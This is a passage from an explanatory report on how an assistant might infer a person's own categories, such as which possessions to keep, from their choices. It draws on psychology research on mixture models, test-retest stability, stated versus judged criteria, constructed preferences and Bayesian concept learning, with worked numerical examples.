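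These groups differed only in degree, so calling them sentimental and practical would be misleading. The larger group chose the phone about half the time and letters no more often than that. Letters distinguish the groups because the smaller group chose them even less often.

Both diet groups' choices were related to "many calories", but in opposite directions. Perhaps the smaller group wanted to gain weight, or they may have overlooked the "not" in "things not to eat or drink" and had no unusual goal. An assistant could similarly mistake a user's misunderstanding of its question for an unusual goal.

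Verheyen and colleagues could interpret 14 groups across the ten categories. In these groups, the best-matching ideal explained an average of 81 percent of the variation in object positions. This is a close fit, although they had three to thirteen ideals to choose from in each category, which makes a good match easier to find. The figure applies to how a group orders the objects, and each member's choices also depend on their own cutoff and partly on chance.

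### Sports, vegetables and the age of the user

Taxonomic categories can divide people too. Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, applied the model to eight of them, using 250 students' judgments of 24 items per category. A single group of students was enough to account for the judgments about fruit, vegetables and furniture. Fish, insects, sports and tools required two groups, and sciences required three.

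For sports, the students split into two groups of almost equal size. Hiking was at position −1.25 in one group and 0.45 in the other, while darts was at 0.38 and −0.95. The group that preferred darts as a sport considered whether an activity has rules, while the group that preferred hiking relied mainly on physical effort. The two groups still agreed about most of the list, since their positions for all 24 items correlated at 0.91.

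Five of these eight taxonomic categories needed more than one group, compared with six of the ten goal-derived ones. The similar proportions don't show that both types of category divide people equally, because the taxonomic lists deliberately included nonmembers and borderline items, whereas students had suggested every item on the goal-derived lists as a member.

An assistant might hope to guess a user's criterion from something it already knows, such as age. Verheyen, Droeshout and Storms (2019), in *Age-Related Degree and Criteria Differences in Semantic Categorization*, compared adults under 62 with older ones on the same eight categories, with 1,868 people in all. The older adults tended to have slightly lower cutoffs, but the difference was reliable for both men and women only for fish and vegetables. For vegetables it was about 0.45, enough to turn a 50 percent chance of accepting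 an item into 61 percent. (Older people may also just say yes more readily in surveys.)

The age groups used nearly the same criteria. About three of the 24 items in a category differed in position between the groups. For example, older men were more willing to call hunting a sport. Overall, the groups' positions had a correlation above 0.99, so an assistant can learn very little about a person's criterion for words like these from their age. The study did not cover keepsakes or trash, where a longer life might matter more.

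Separating cutoffs from criteria in this way requires an assumption, even when each person's group is known. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026), a review of methods for comparing groups, gives a five-item example that also applies to categories. Suppose older people treat the first three items exactly as younger people do, but accept the last two more readily, by 0.6 and 0.8 on the log-odds scale. An analyst could instead assume that both groups treat the fifth item alike. Older people would then seem more lenient by 0.8 in general but, relative to that, stricter on the first three items by 0.8 and on the fourth by 0.2.

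Both descriptions predict exactly the same answers. The analyst can prefer one only by making a further assumption, for example that the groups treat most items alike.

### Working out one new user's group

Once a model has learned the groups from earlier users, an assistant can use it to infer a new user's criterion. As an invented example, suppose 60 percent of users belong to a sentimental group and 40 percent to a practical one, and α is 1.5 in both. Sofia is a new user with a cutoff of 0.

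| Object | β in the sentimental group | β in the practical group |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 1 | −1 |
| Phone | 0 | 1 |

Sofia saves the letters and leaves the phone. If she is in the sentimental group, her chance of saving the letters was 0.818 and her chance of leaving the phone was 0.5. The model treats the two choices as independent once the group and the cutoff are fixed, so the chance of both was 0.818 × 0.5 = 0.409. If she is in the practical group, each choice had a 0.182 chance, so the chance of both was 0.182 × 0.182, or about 0.033.

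Bayes' rule multiplies each of these by the prior for its group and compares the results:

P(sentimental, given her choices) = (0.6 × 0.409) / (0.6 × 0.409 + 0.4 × 0.033) ≈ 0.95.

Two choices have raised the assistant's confidence from 60 to 95 percent. Other answers would have told it less.

| Sofia's choices | Chance that she is in the sentimental group |
|---|---|
| Saves the letters, leaves the phone | 95% |
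| Saves both | 80% |
| Leaves both | 48% |
| Leaves the letters, saves the phone | 17% |

In practice the assistant wouldn't know Sofia's cutoff. If it considers −1 and 1 equally likely, it can average the chances of her choices under the two cutoffs. For the choices she made, the result is still 95 percent. If she had saved both objects, the result would fall from 80 to 72 percent, because a person who saves a lot may have a low cutoff.

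The example exaggerates how strongly the larger group of students favored letters. But the answer is still 92 percent even if letters have a position of 0 in the sentimental group, the same as the phone, because most of the evidence comes from how badly her choices fit the practical group.

The assistant can now make predictions about things Sofia hasn't mentioned. Suppose pictures have a position of 2 in the sentimental group and −0.5 in the practical group, and car keys have positions of −0.5 and 1.5. Before Sofia chose anything, the assistant would have given the pictures a 70 percent chance and the keys 55 percent, so it would have saved both. After her two choices, the pictures have a 92 percent chance and the keys 35 percent.

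These predictions average over both groups, weighted by how likely Sofia is to belong to each. Wallin and Huang warn against assigning each person to the most probable group and treating that as known. If Sofia had saved both objects, for example, the assistant would be 80 percent sure that she was sentimental. Averaging over both groups would then give the car keys a 44 percent chance, while treating her as certainly sentimental would give them 32 percent.

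Ruth's group applies only to this goal, and people can change their criterion between occasions, as she did in the week of the move.

### Groups with nothing in common

Some groups are just the people who don't fit the other groups. For things to put in a car, 91 percent of the students behaved consistently, and Verheyen and colleagues call the other 9 percent a "rest" group. Most people in the rest group chose a deck of cards, which hardly anyone else did, but the model couldn't predict their choices closely. Its estimates for them were also too unreliable to interpret, so we can say only that they didn't choose as the others did. The problem was more widespread for wedding gifts, where both the largest and the smallest of the three groups were like this.

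To check this explanation, Verheyen and colleagues simulated 254 people, of whom 200 shared one ranking of 25 objects and 54 each had a random ranking. Over five such simulations, the model assigned 1,262 of 1,270 people to the correct group.

They also simulated 254 people with random rankings, and the information criterion favored a single group. A single group can therefore mean either that everybody shares a criterion or that nobody does. The object positions help distinguish the two cases, because every object in the random simulation had close to a 50 percent chance of selection. If a new user seems to belong to a random group like this, the assistant can learn little from other people's choices and should rely on the user's own.

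A wrong assumption about cutoffs can also lead an analysis to find an extra group. The model assumes that cutoffs follow a bell curve. Suppose everyone shares one ranking, but half save almost nothing and half save almost everything. Two bell curves fit their cutoffs better than one, so an analysis might find two groups even though there is only one criterion.

Wallin and Huang recommend fitting an additional model in which the groups differ only in their cutoffs. Verheyen and Storms didn't do this in 2013, but their result for hiking and darts is hard to explain by cutoffs alone, because changing the cutoffs can't reverse the order of two items. They acknowledge that people may instead differ by degrees in how much weight they give each property, and that the method divides them into separate groups anyway.

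Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) found far more variety in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, estimating that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning. They asked about 1,800 people questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. When a question was repeated, people gave the same answer 88 percent of the time, but two people picked at random agreed only about half the time.

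Part of the gap probably comes from the methods. Marti and colleagues asked about similarity and features, not category membership, and their model has no term for a person's cutoff. In a second experiment, they asked yes-or-no questions such as whether a finch is smart. Two people could agree about how smart finches are but disagree about how smart an animal must be to count as "smart". Verheyen's model could put these people in the same group, but Marti's would separate them if they disagreed in this way often enough.

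The number of groups thus depends partly on what the model counts as a difference. An assistant needs groups that help it predict what a new user will do, not the true number of groups, if there is one.

### Whose phone is it?

The students in 2015 were choosing among words on a list, and nobody told them whether "letters" meant letters from a grandmother or from the tax office. Ruth's assistant, by contrast, has to deal with particular letters and a particular watch.

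Even a phone can be a keepsake. *Behavioral interactions and emotional engagement with loss-related objects in bereavement* reports that 208 of 250 bereaved people had kept objects after the death, and 45 of them had kept personal items such as phones, combs, radios or mugs. In a fire, Sofia might leave her own phone behind but go back for her mother's.

Ownership can matter for trivial objects as well. In *Neural correlates of overvaluation and the effort to save possessions*, participants decorated pretzels and then worked to save their own and other people's. Their average effort score was 5.7 for their own pretzels and 3.7 for the others. They also worked harder for nicer pretzels, whoever had made them, and they agreed about which ones were nicer.

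The model could therefore represent an object's position as β_go + δ_io, where β_go is what the object is worth to the group and δ_io is what it means to this person. If Sofia's cutoff is 0, a phone with a β of 0 has a 50 percent chance of being in her category. If the phone was her mother's and that adds 2 to its position, the chance rises to 95 percent. The assistant can estimate β from other users' choices, but it can learn δ only from Sofia or from what it knows about her life.

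The lists also differ from a home in that every student saw every object, so leaving one out was a choice. In one of the collections that Öhman and colleagues studied, one person had labeled only 184 of 1,677 passages, and they caution that a blank doesn't mean the person judged the passage to have no emotion. Similarly, a charger may be in Ruth's drawer only because she forgot it, and an assistant that assumes she chose to keep it will misjudge both her criterion and her cutoff.

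The judgments in the 2013 and 2015 studies came from students, who may own few heirlooms and have had little practice parting with things. The groups and their sizes could be quite different among retired people leaving a family home, so a prior based on students might be a poor starting point.

### An average that fits nobody

If an assistant ignored the groups and ranked objects by overall popularity, it could produce an order that nobody holds. The invented numbers for Sofia's two groups show how. For people with a cutoff of 0, the chances of saving each object are as follows.

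| Object | Sentimental group | Practical group | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 95% | 32% | 70% |
| Phone | 50% | 82% | 63% |
| Letters | 82% | 18% | 56% |
| Car keys | 32% | 90% | 55% |

Suppose there is time to save two things. The sentimental group would save the pictures and the letters, and the practical group would save the car keys and the phone. An assistant that follows the last column saves the pictures and the phone, a pair that is neither group's first choice. It also ranks the phone above the letters, although the sentimental group, which makes up 60 percent of its users, ranks them the other way. Verheyen and colleagues warn that when people with different criteria are mixed together, the criterion that seems to explain their choices may be one that none of them used.

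Averaging across users can go wrong even when everyone uses the same criterion. If half the users save anything with a little sentimental value and the other half save only their most precious possession, the average cutoff falls between the two and suits neither group.

Users may not warn the assistant that their categories are unusual, because people are poor judges of this. Marti and colleagues asked participants how many others would give the same answer. The typical guess was about two thirds, even for answers that almost nobody else gave.

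## How stable a person's categories are, and how well people can describe them

An assistant that learned in March how Ruth sorts her things can rely on that knowledge in April only if she still sorts them the same way. Psychologists test such stability by asking people the same questions twice. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked students whether items belonged to categories such as fish and sports, and asked them again a month later. The students changed 12 percent of their answers. For comparison, 17 percent of answers differed from the majority answer. A later replication by other psychologists found 10 percent of answers changed and 19 percent differed from the majority.

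These categories were all taxonomic. Verheyen and colleagues added goal-derived ones in 2019, in the paper with the chess and hiking example. Sixty first-year psychology students judged 132 item-category pairs twice, about a month apart. The taxonomic categories were fish, sports and tools. The goal-derived ones were things to rescue from a burning house, ways to travel between Brussels and London, and hunting weapons.

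The students changed 16 percent of their answers for the taxonomic categories and 19 percent for the goal-derived ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Verheyen and colleagues had expected a bigger difference, since ad hoc categories are less established in memory. They suggest that the category of things to rescue from a fire may no longer be ad hoc for most people. Only eight items got the same answer from every student both times: goldfish, trout, skiing, swimming, tennis, axes, hammers and, for the burning house, people.

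### Did the students change their criterion?

Psychologists had usually attributed changed answers to a shifting cutoff, with a person accepting slightly fewer borderline items in a month when they are stricter. To check this, Verheyen and colleagues used their mixture model to assign each student to a criterion group in each session. For at least one of the six categories, 73 percent of the students switched groups.

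That figure makes people sound more changeable than they were. Each student had six chances to switch, and together they switched 67 times out of a possible 360, or 19 percent. If every student had an independent 19 percent chance of switching in each category, about 71 percent would switch at least once. So the switches seem to have been spread across the students rather than concentrated in a few of them.

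As Verheyen and colleagues point out, the rate is probably too high for categories in general, because they picked categories already known to divide people into two groups. Some of the switches could also be errors by the model, which bases each assignment on only 20 or 24 answers. However, the students who switched tended to fit one group clearly in one session and the other group clearly in the next, which is evidence against such errors. A stronger check would be to simulate students who never change their criterion and count how often the model still assigns them to different groups in the two sessions.

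### How accurate can a learner be?

If Ruth contradicts herself, no assistant can predict all her answers. The limit on accuracy depends on where her answers change as well as how many change, so subtracting the share of changed answers from 100 percent is not enough to calculate it.

Suppose Ruth says "keep" to a given object with a fixed probability *p*, independently each time. Two of her answers then differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). An assistant does best by always predicting her more likely answer, which is right with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger.

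For goal-derived categories, 19 percent of answers changed. At one extreme, all the changes come from objects for which she is equally likely to give either answer. Half of her answers about such objects change, so they make up 38 percent of the objects. The assistant gets half of those and all of the others right, for a total of 81 percent. At the other extreme, she has the same small chance of giving an unusual answer for every object. If *p* is the probability of her usual answer, setting 2*p*(1 − *p*) equal to 0.19 gives *p* = 0.89, so the assistant can be right 89 percent of the time. Any other mixture falls between these two figures.

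| Repeat test | Answers changed | Limit if the changes come from coin-flip items | Limit if all items are equally uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCloskey and Glucksberg | 12% | 88% | 94% |
| Verheyen and colleagues, taxonomic | 16% | 84% | 91% |
| Verheyen and colleagues, goal-derived | 19% | 81% | 89% |

A developer who reports 97 percent accuracy on answers like these has probably tested the system on something easier. The limit for a whole home should be higher, though, because the lists in the 2019 study consisted mainly of borderline items. Most of what passes through Ruth's kitchen bin is eggshells and wrappers, and she is unlikely to change her mind about those. (The study also counted a switch between "yes" and "unknown" as a changed answer, which raises the percentages somewhat.)

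### When a changed answer follows a changed goal

These limits assume that the assistant can't find out why an answer changed. Knowing the reason can raise them. Ruth changed her answer on three of the six objects in her box (the stub, the cable and the chipped mug) between clearing the cupboard and moving house. An assistant that met both occasions equally often and ignored her goal could be right about those three only half the time, so its accuracy across all six could be at most 75 percent. An assistant that knew which occasion it was could get all six right both times.

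The students in the 2019 study answered identical questions in each session, but they could have had different goals in mind each time. Verheyen and colleagues give the example of travel between Brussels and London, where people may want both speed and comfort but give more weight to one of them on a particular day. For taxonomic categories, they suggest that people have several meanings available, such as fish as a zoologist understands it and fish as seafood.

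The pattern of changes can help an assistant tell these cases apart. As the cable showed, a higher cutoff alone can't explain why some items enter a category while others leave it. A new criterion can, and the items it brings in have something in common. Random changes also go in both directions, but they should be scattered among the borderline items and unrelated to any one property. This comparison might work with sixty objects, but with six the assistant would be guessing.

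The time between questions also affects how consistent a person's answers are. Hampton (2020), in *Investigating Individual Differences in Concepts*, describes repeat tests by Barsalou in which people ranked the members of categories by typicality. The correlation between a person's first and second rankings fell during the first 24 hours and then leveled off at about 0.8. Testing a learner on the same afternoon that the person first answered will therefore overstate how well it has learned their categories. But the leveling off suggests that much of what people say on one day lasts.

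People's answers also match their own earlier answers much better than they match other people's. In Barsalou's tests, the correlation between two different people was 0.3 to 0.6. Francis Bellezza asked students to list category members twice, a week apart, and found agreement of about 0.7 within a person and 0.4 between people. For definitions, the figures were 0.5 and 0.2. Learning one person's categories is worth attempting because people have these lasting personal versions of a concept, which Hampton calls "idio-prototypes".

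The figures for definitions are the lowest in both comparisons. People's definitions of a word seem less stable than their judgments about what it covers.

### Stated properties and judged examples

The quickest way to learn Ruth's criterion would be to ask her. This works only if the properties she names are the ones she uses, that is, if her intension matches her extension. In *When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions*, Hampton and Passanisi (2016) tested whether differences between people's intensions correspond to differences between their extensions.

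In one study, students rated how typical items were of a category and how important properties were to it. The researchers then calculated how similar each pair of students' typicality ratings were, and how similar their importance ratings were. For example, two students who agree that physical effort matters most in a sport should also tend to agree that hiking is a more typical sport than snooker.

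Across five samples, students who stressed similar properties did not favor more similar examples than other students did.

Hampton checked several other explanations for this result. The students repeated both tasks a week or two later, and pairs who had answered a task similarly tended to do so again, so the differences between people weren't just noise. Similarity in one category carried over only slightly to other categories, so a shared style of using the rating scale can't explain it either. The properties were also relevant, since the more of them an item had, the more typical the students as a group considered it, with a correlation of about 0.8. They explained the average judgment very well but not how one student's judgments differed from another's.

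Hampton tentatively suggests that people judge examples by comparing each one with a general impression of the category. When they judge properties, they try to work out a rule, and they draw on what they have heard or read about the subject. Ruth's phrase "stuff with no story to it" might then express her opinions about how one ought to treat possessions, while she actually sorts them on some other basis.

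Expertise doesn't necessarily help people describe their categories. Hampton mentions a survey in which members of scientific societies for the study of behavior often defined "behavior" in a way that contradicted their own judgments about what counts as behavior.

Hampton and Passanisi later had 188 students in Sicily rank examples and properties one straight after the other, using only two categories, sports and fish. This time the two kinds of similarity were weakly correlated, at 0.25 for sports and 0.29 for fish, compared with 0.16 when they compared one category's examples with the other's properties. But when they told students to make their two rankings consistent, the correlation for sports dropped to 0.03. Each figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.09, so the drop could be partly luck, but there is no sign that the instruction made students more consistent.

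### A more direct test

Djalal, Hampton and colleagues (2018), in *Relationship between Extensions and Intensions in Categorization*, questioned Hampton's own earlier result, arguing that comparing pairs of people is a poor way to look for this link. The similarity scores are unreliable, with repeat correlations averaging about 0.35, and two unreliable measures can't correlate strongly even when the things they measure do. People can also agree about a property but not about which items have it. Ruth and Daniel might both say that they keep what is useful, but disagree about whether a leaking mug is useful.

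Djalal and colleagues therefore tried to predict each person's choices from that person's own properties. In their first experiment, 16 adults listed properties for eight categories, such as fruit and musical instruments, as if explaining the words to somebody who didn't know them. Then they picked each category's members from 15 pictures. Other people judged which properties each picture had. Each picture then got two scores for each participant, one counting the properties that participant had listed and one counting those that only other participants had listed.

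Comparing pairs of people again showed no clear relationship, with average correlations of 0.03 and −0.07. But the properties participants listed did help to predict their own choices. To check that this link was specific to each person, Djalal and colleagues randomly matched each person's properties with somebody else's choices, and repeated the shuffle 1,000 times. In about 99 percent of the shuffles, the properties predicted choices less well than when they were matched with the choices of the person who listed them.

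The properties that participants hadn't listed also helped, and carried more than twice as much weight as the listed ones. People apparently use properties that they don't think of when asked for a description.

The second experiment tested that idea. Eighty students read a ready-made list of properties for insects, tools and sciences and marked the ones that applied. Now the properties they marked predicted their choices well, and the ones they left unmarked added nothing reliable. The advantage over somebody else's properties appeared in every shuffle. So people recognize their own criteria better than they can recall them. Asked outright, Ruth says "stuff with no story to it". If she saw a list that included "somebody made it", "I couldn't replace it" and "it still works", she might mark two of the three and tell the assistant a good deal more. (Whether a list like this is better than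 asking about particular objects is a separate question.)

The experiments establish that the link exists, but finding it in 99 percent of shuffles doesn't show that it is strong, because even a tiny advantage can appear that often.

### How much does a person's own definition add?

Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, asked 125 people to define nine concepts in 100 to 150 characters each: plant, flower, rose, clothing, jacket, blazer, game, board game and chess. The same people answered 18 questions about which of two descriptions better matched their understanding of a concept. For example, they chose between a tall oak in a wild forest and a small orchid in a pot for "plant".

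A sentence encoder, a type of model, then converted each definition and description into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The prediction was that people would choose the description whose list was closer to that of their own definition.

| Basis for predicting a person's choice | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 50.0% |
| Another participant's definition | 60.6% |
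| The person's own definition | 63.0% |
| The person's own answer to the same question earlier | 89.3% |

A person's own definitions beat guessing by 13 percentage points, and a stranger's beat it by 10.6. Durstewitz and Buehler put the plausible range for the 2.4-point difference at 0.8 to 4.0 points, so the advantage of a person's own definitions is probably real but small.

The results for individual questions are even less encouraging. Predictions from the definitions were most accurate on a question about chess, at 92 percent, but 112 of the 118 people had chosen the same answer. On the two questions about jackets, which divided people almost evenly, the predictions were slightly worse than chance, at 49 and 48 percent. Always predicting the more popular answer to each question would have been right 72 percent of the time, without using the definitions. The comparison isn't entirely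 fair, because the encoder had no information about anyone's choices, but an assistant with many users will often have such information.

The study may underestimate what people can convey. People asked for a short definition tend to write like a dictionary, and four fifths of the participants weren't native speakers of English, the language they wrote in. Durstewitz and Buehler also removed 13 definitions that contained too little information about the concept. In one of these, the writer called plants boring and admitted to always forgetting to water them. Although this doesn't define a plant, an assistant should know it before deciding whether to keep that person's houseplants.

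The results also depend on the method, since all the predictions rely on the distance between encoded sentences. Two other encoders reached 63.3 and 61.1 percent overall, but the encoders' predictions differed greatly on particular questions. Asked whether a T-shirt or a pair of shoes was the better example of clothing, all but one of 115 people chose the T-shirt. The main encoder predicted only 64 percent of these choices correctly, and the other two about 94 percent. A language model that reasoned about the definitions might predict choices from them more accurately than any of the three.

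The 89.3 percent may also be inflated, because it comes from three questions repeated within a single session and people could have remembered their answers.

Above all, the study tested typicality, not membership. Someone may find an oak a more typical plant than an orchid, but both are plants. Ruth's assistant has to decide which things are in the category, and the experiments by Djalal and colleagues come closer to testing that.

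### What people don't think to mention

People who assume that everyone shares their category have little reason to spell it out. In research by Marti and colleagues, the people who overestimated agreement still guessed higher for answers that nearly everybody gave, so they weren't just ignoring the question.

That research concerned similarity and features. Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd (2019), in *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings*, had found the same bias when people decide whether a word applies. They gave 104 people 200 cases, mostly borderline ones, such as whether dusk is day or night and whether a 17-year-old is an adult or a child. The participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them. Most of their guesses were well above half, and the second most common guess was all 100. They weren't answering carelessly, since they gave the same answer 86 percent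 of the time when the question came back in slightly different words. (This excludes a few people whose answers were too inconsistent to use.)

If Daniel tells an assistant to throw out "anything broken", he probably won't add that a chipped mug isn't broken as long as it holds coffee. He may well think the meaning of "broken" already excludes such a mug.

### Do people have a category before anyone asks?

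Some psychologists doubt that people always have settled preferences to describe, so it may be wrong to assume, as this report has so far, that Ruth has a category and describes it badly. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviewed two decades of this research and concluded that people often construct a preference while they are answering a question about it.

His main evidence is a type of experiment on gambling, which he and Sarah Lichtenstein once ran in a Las Vegas casino. They offered people two bets:

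| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 in 12, to win 12 chips | 1 in 12, to lose 24 chips |
| Long shot | 2 in 12, to win 79 chips | 10 in 12, to lose 5 chips |

Both bets are worth nine chips on average. When people chose between them, about half picked each. When the same people named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 88 percent set a higher price on the long shot. Among those who had just chosen the safer bet, 87 percent did so. If people had a fixed ranking of the two bets, choosing and pricing should produce the same ranking.

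Slovic's explanation is that a price is an amount of money, so naming one draws attention to the amounts people could win. In a related experiment, the share of such reversals fell from 41 to 24 percent when the prizes were things like a movie pass or a dinner for two. When people choose directly, they favor whichever consideration they find most important, perhaps because it is the easiest to justify.

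Something similar could happen with Ruth's box. "Keep or throw out?" might make her think of her father, while "What's the least you would sell this for?" might make her think of what old watches sell for. An assistant that asked both questions could get different rankings and have no way to tell which was hers. She may also decide what matters to her only as she works through the box. Simon (2008) notes that people often change their preferences while making a decision. If Ruth does, her answers about the first few objects would be the least reliable.

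In repeat tests, people consistently agree with themselves more than with others, which seems to contradict this view. If people made up their answers from nothing each time they were asked, Ruth's answers should match her own from a month earlier no better than they match Daniel's, since both hear the same question. Hampton takes this self-agreement, at least at first sight, as evidence that each person has a lasting version of the concept.

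But both findings could be true. Each of these repeat tests asked the same type of question both times, so they can't show how people would have answered a different type. Ruth could construct her answer from scratch each time and still arrive at the same one, because the same question leads her to the same memories. Some of the gamblers kept their contradictory preferences so reliably that an experimenter could repeatedly take money from them by trading the bets back and forth.

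To separate the two views, a psychologist would have to vary the wording as well as the date. The same people would sort the same objects several times, and the psychologist would measure how consistent each person's answers were.

| What differs between the two sortings | If people have a settled category for each goal | If the question shapes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the date | high agreement | high agreement |
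| Only the type of question | high agreement | low agreement |
| Only the goal | lower agreement | lower agreement |

Only the middle row distinguishes the two views, and the repeat tests belong in the top row. The psychologist would also have to state the goal every time, because asking for a selling price suggests that the goal is to sell. It would help to record what people do unprompted, such as going back to the bin for a ticket stub.

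The answer could easily differ from one object to the next. Slovic limits his claim to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as careers, houses and surgery. Unlike a chipped mug, a dead father's watch might require such a choice. Practice may also matter. Economists struggled to eliminate the reversals with bets until they used markets where people traded repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. Someone who has cleared out several houses may already have settled questions that Ruth, with one cardboard box, is still working out.

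## Inferring a category from a few examples

Suppose Ruth is emptying an old desk and, for this job at least, knows what she wants to keep. She takes out a letter, a recipe card and a birthday card, tells her assistant that they are keepsakes, and asks it to find the rest. Her grandmother wrote all three by hand, and the paper is old. Of the hundred things in the desk, five came from her grandmother (the other two are a brooch and a thimble), ten are handwritten, and forty are on old paper, including all ten handwritten things. The assistant has to infer which of these three groups Ruth means.

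Bayesian concept learning is a way of answering such questions. Cognitive scientists developed it to explain how people can work out what a word covers from only a few examples. The learner starts with a set of candidate rules, each of which covers certain objects, and a prior probability for each rule. It also needs a likelihood, which is the probability of getting these examples if a given rule is the right one. Bayes' rule combines them, as it did when the assistant was working out Sofia's group:

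P(*h* | *X*) = P(*X* | *h*) P(*h*) / Σ P(*X* | *h*′) P(*h*′).

Here *h* is a rule, *X* is the set of examples, and the sum runs over all the candidates. The result is the rule's posterior probability. As with Sofia's groups, a prediction averages over the candidates, so the chance that a new object *y* belongs is the sum of the posteriors of the rules that cover it:

P(*y* belongs | *X*) = Σ P(*h* | *X*), over the rules *h* that cover *y*.

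### Why the examples favor small categories

All three rules fit Ruth's examples. But if she were keeping old paper in general, she could have taken out any of forty things, and it would be quite a coincidence that all three came from her grandmother. If she picks at random from the objects that her rule covers, the probability of any particular example is 1 divided by the number of those objects. For *n* examples, the likelihood is

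P(*X* | *h*) = (1 / size of *h*)ⁿ.

A rule that doesn't cover all the examples has a likelihood of zero. Among the rules that do, smaller ones gain, and they gain more with each example. Psychologists call this the size principle. With equal priors, the assistant gets these results:

| Rule | Objects covered | Probability of the three examples | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| From my grandmother | 5 | 1 in 125 | 0.887 |
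| Handwritten | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.111 |
| Old paper | 40 | 1 in 64,000 | 0.002 |

After only one example, the posteriors would have been 0.62, 0.31 and 0.08. (The formula lets Ruth pick the same object twice, which she wouldn't do. If she picks three different objects, the final figures are about 0.92, 0.08 and 0.001.)

The assistant can now be 89 percent sure that the brooch is a keepsake, although it looks nothing like the examples. A handwritten shopping list has an 11 percent chance of being a keepsake, because two of the less likely rules cover it. An old gas bill has almost no chance.

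The priors still matter a lot. The rule "from my grandmother, apart from the thimble" covers four objects and fits the examples, so its likelihood is almost twice that of "from my grandmother". The assistant should still reject it because hardly anybody has a rule like that, and only a low prior can make it do so. There are countless such rules, and a learner would learn nothing if it took them all seriously.

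The size principle also applies to ranges. Suppose Ruth is keeping letters from some period of her family's life and volunteers three of them. The assistant compares the shortest period that contains all three with one that is ten years longer. If the letters date from 1961, 1962 and 1963, the ratio of the longer period's likelihood to the shorter one's is (2/12)³, or about 0.005. If they date from 1951, 1962 and 1980, the ratio is (29/39)³, or about 0.41. With six letters spread over the same 29 years, the ratio falls to about 0.17.

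In this model, more examples can make a borderline object less likely to belong to the category. Nosofsky's exemplar model has trouble reproducing this effect because it adds up similarities. Each extra keepsake from the early 1960s makes it slightly more likely to classify a letter from 1973 as a keepsake, unless someone also changes the attention weights.

### Who picked the examples?

Now suppose that Ruth says nothing at first. The assistant picks up the same letter, recipe card and birthday card, asks about each one, and she says yes three times. She was certain to say yes under all three rules, so each rule keeps its prior probability of one third.

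| Object | Chance that it is a keepsake if Ruth picked the examples | Chance if the assistant picked them |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmother's brooch | 89% | 33% |
| Handwritten shopping list | 11% | 67% |
| Old gas bill | 0.2% | 33% |

The objects and answers are the same in both columns, but the brooch and the shopping list have swapped places. An assistant that stored only "three keepsakes" could not tell which column applies. Psychologists call the first case strong sampling, because the examples come from inside the category, and the second weak sampling. A set of examples can also mix the two. If Ruth volunteers one card and confirms two more that the assistant suggests, only the volunteered card counts toward the size principle, and the assistant should be 62 percent sure of the grandmother rule instead of 89 percent.

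In 2007, Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum tested whether people draw this distinction. Participants learned a made-up word such as "wug" from three examples. According to the textbook chapter *Sampling assumptions*, the word could cover all circles with lines in them or only the blue ones. In one condition, a teacher who knew the word picked all three examples. In the other, the teacher picked one, and the learner guessed the other two and found out that the guesses were right. Both groups had three examples of the narrow kind, but people were more likely to restrict the word to that kind if the teacher had picked them all.

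The study was small, with 14 adults and 24 children. Lewis and Frank's *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning* (2016) reported five attempts to repeat it, with 1,185 people recruited in total. All five differences were in the expected direction, but only the last two were statistically clear. The effect in the original adults was 1.49 on a scale where 0.5 counts as medium, with a plausible range of 0.01 to 2.97. Lewis and Frank pooled all seven results and estimated the effect at 0.53, about a third as large.

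They also had to leave out about a third of their participants. Some had answered inconsistently. Others were learners who tried a different kind of object when it was their turn to guess, and so no longer had the same three examples as the teacher's group. Those learners may have had the broadest idea of the word, so dropping them could have made the effect look smaller than it is.

People seem to take account of who picked the examples, but less strongly and less consistently than the formula predicts. Peterson (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, considers it far from settled whether the size principle should count as a law of how people generalize.

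Unlike the participants, who were interpreting a teacher's examples, an assistant also has to know how Ruth picks hers, and she may not pick at random. If her grandmother's papers were lying in a bundle at the top of the drawer, she might have grabbed the first three keepsakes she saw. The bundle's position would then explain the coincidence, and 89 percent would be too high. The principle also doesn't apply to a drawer that Ruth has already sorted, because she made a decision about everything in it. In that case, the assistant learns most from what she threw out. One old letter in the wastebasket rules out both "handwritten" and "old paper", provided she meant to put it there.

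### What other people's choices contribute

Equal priors were only a convenience, and an assistant with many users can instead set the prior for each rule to the share of earlier users who followed it. Suppose that among people who emptied a desk, 80 percent kept whatever was handwritten, 10 percent kept one relative's things and 10 percent kept all the old paper. Ruth's three examples favor the grandmother rule over the handwriting rule by 8 to 1, but the priors favor the handwriting rule by 8 to 1, so the odds are even. A fourth volunteered example that fits both rules would make the odds 2 to 1 for the grandmother rule.

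Other people can supply a prior for the cutoff in the same way. Suppose Ruth judges things by attachment on a scale from 0 to 1. Each time she sorts something, the assistant gets a rough reading of her cutoff, for example by taking the midpoint between the least precious thing she kept and the most precious thing she threw out. If people's cutoffs follow a bell curve with variance τ², and the errors in the readings follow one with variance σ², the best estimate is a weighted average:

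estimate = *w* × (average of her own readings) + (1 − *w*) × (average over other people).

Each source counts in proportion to its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. The average of *n* readings has a precision of *n*/σ², and what the assistant knows about people in general has a precision of 1/τ². The weight on Ruth's own data is therefore

*w* = (*n*/σ²) / (*n*/σ² + 1/τ²) = *n* / (*n* + *k*), where *k* = σ²/τ².

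*k* is the number of readings at which Ruth's own data count as much as everybody else's. If cutoffs typically differ by 0.1 between people and a reading is typically off by 0.2, then *k* is 0.2²/0.1², or 4. Suppose the average cutoff is 0.50, but Ruth's readings average 0.30.

| Readings from Ruth | Weight on her own data | Estimated cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.46 |
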